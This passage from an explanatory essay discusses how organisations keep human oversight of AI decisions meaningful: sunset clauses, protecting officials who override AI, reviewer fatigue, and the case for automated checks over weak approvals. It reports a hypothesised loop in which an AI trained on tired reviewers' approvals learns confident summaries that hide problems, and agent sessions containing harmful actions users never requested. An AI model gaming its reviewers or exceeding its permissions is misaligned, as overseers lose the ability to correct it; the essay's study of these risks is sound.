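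A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. The ministry could, for instance, publish the list of rejected bids two weeks before the budget vote. The department that asked for the flood defences would then see straight away that they had been left out of the budget, without the minister having to check anything.

A decision with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so people don't have to act to stop it. For example, an AI's permission to award small grants could lapse after two years unless an independent audit supports renewal. But renewal can become a formality. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020. The organisation also has to be able to manage once the permission lapses, or it will renew out of fear.

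### Protection for people who refuse

One reason Polish clerks rarely changed the computer's decision was that they feared trouble with their supervisors, and better briefings would not have removed that fear. In the earlier example about blame, an official expected five times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, so the official had a reason to override only when more than 83% sure the AI was wrong. If the employer reduces that ratio to two, the threshold falls to 67%.

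An employer can keep officials free to refuse an AI's recommendation by requiring the same paperwork for accepting it as for rejecting it, and by judging a refusal on what the official knew at the time. Formal permission to refuse isn't enough, because an official may have the right to object to a payment but no way to stop it before it leaves the account. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen for clinicians who oversee medical AI. The proposal lists the authority to challenge a recommendation and the practical ability to intervene as separate conditions, alongside knowledge and time.

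Rules that protect good refusals also protect bad ones. Swedish caseworkers were fairly free to override their algorithm, and the results were slightly worse. It may be safer to protect officials' ability to pause a decision than their ability to refuse it outright. Any official could send a recommendation to a second reviewer without proving it wrong, and the reviewer would decide. For a minister, the best protection may be an alternative budget that officials keep ready.

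### A programme for employers and developers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, combines many of these ideas. It argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers and employers, rather than users, should be responsible for preventing this. Its proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | One of the proposals | A possible version for a finance ministry |
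|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | ask what assumption an approval rests on | the minister writes down the forecast that matters most |
| Decision design | review related actions together | officials see all of one department's cuts on a single page |
| Behavioural monitoring | track whether reviewers seek more evidence when the stakes rise | managers compare how many documents officials open for large and small grants |
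| Training | teach people which errors to expect | analysts study the budget system's past mistakes |
| Workload | move people between assisted and unassisted work | analysts spend part of each year on a team that works without AI |
| Role design | keep oversight away from people who benefit from approval | the team that bought the system doesn't evaluate it |

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that gets worse with time. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired reviewers quickly approve confident, simple summaries, training may count those approvals as successes and make the system produce more such summaries, which would make it even harder for reviewers to notice problems. To detect this, the paper suggests checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer gets tired. This loop is a hypothesis, but each step is plausible.

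They expect some critics to reply that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions and asks for permission along the way, which is much harder to follow. They also admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Officials who know that the ministry counts opened documents may open more without reading any.

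The paper argues for its programme but doesn't test whether the whole programme works. Its best argument for combining remedies is that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Cognitive forcing depends much more on the reviewer's effort, which may be one reason its results have been uneven.

### The case for removing weak human checks

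Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If reviewers catch so little, organisations could use automated checks for routine decisions instead of asking reviewers to approve them, and have people set goals and audit results.

Anthropic made this argument when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts, partly because its paid testers had approved most of the planted dangerous commands. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, though, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

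Medicine has a similar debate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that a human reviewer adds noise when an AI consistently outperforms people at a task. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes law professor Nicholson Price's proposal to test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight. After approval, experts would check random samples. Price argues that systems that don't need constant supervision would reduce the burden on overstretched doctors and bring care to more people.

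The heart-sound trial gives this view some support. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer. When the AI was always wrong, they were still right 58% of the time. If the AI always performed at one of these two levels and every error mattered equally, human review would be worth keeping only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time, and a hospital would hope to detect such frequent failures by other means.

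The argument is strongest where an organisation can define an error in advance and undo it afterwards. A simple program that compared the departments' bids with the finished budget would have found the missing flood defences in seconds, more reliably than a tired official. The argument is weaker for high-level decisions, because no automated check can settle whether the defences matter more than a railway, and a second AI may share the first one's preference. Even Anthropic's system switches to manual approval when the automated check keeps blocking the agent, so people decide the cases the machine could not resolve.

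A ministry can choose between the two views for each type of decision by planting errors and measuring how many are caught. If officials catch 10% of planted errors in grant files and an automated check catches 90%, the ministry has little reason to keep asking for signatures on grants. Officials could spend the time saved on the few decisions that commit the most money or are hardest to reverse.

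An organisation that removes routine approvals still needs skilled people. An auditor who examines one grant in a hundred must know what a bad grant looks like, and the doctors who do Price's spot checks must be able to read a scan without help. They would get less practice from everyday work than they do now, so the organisation would have to pay for their practice separately.
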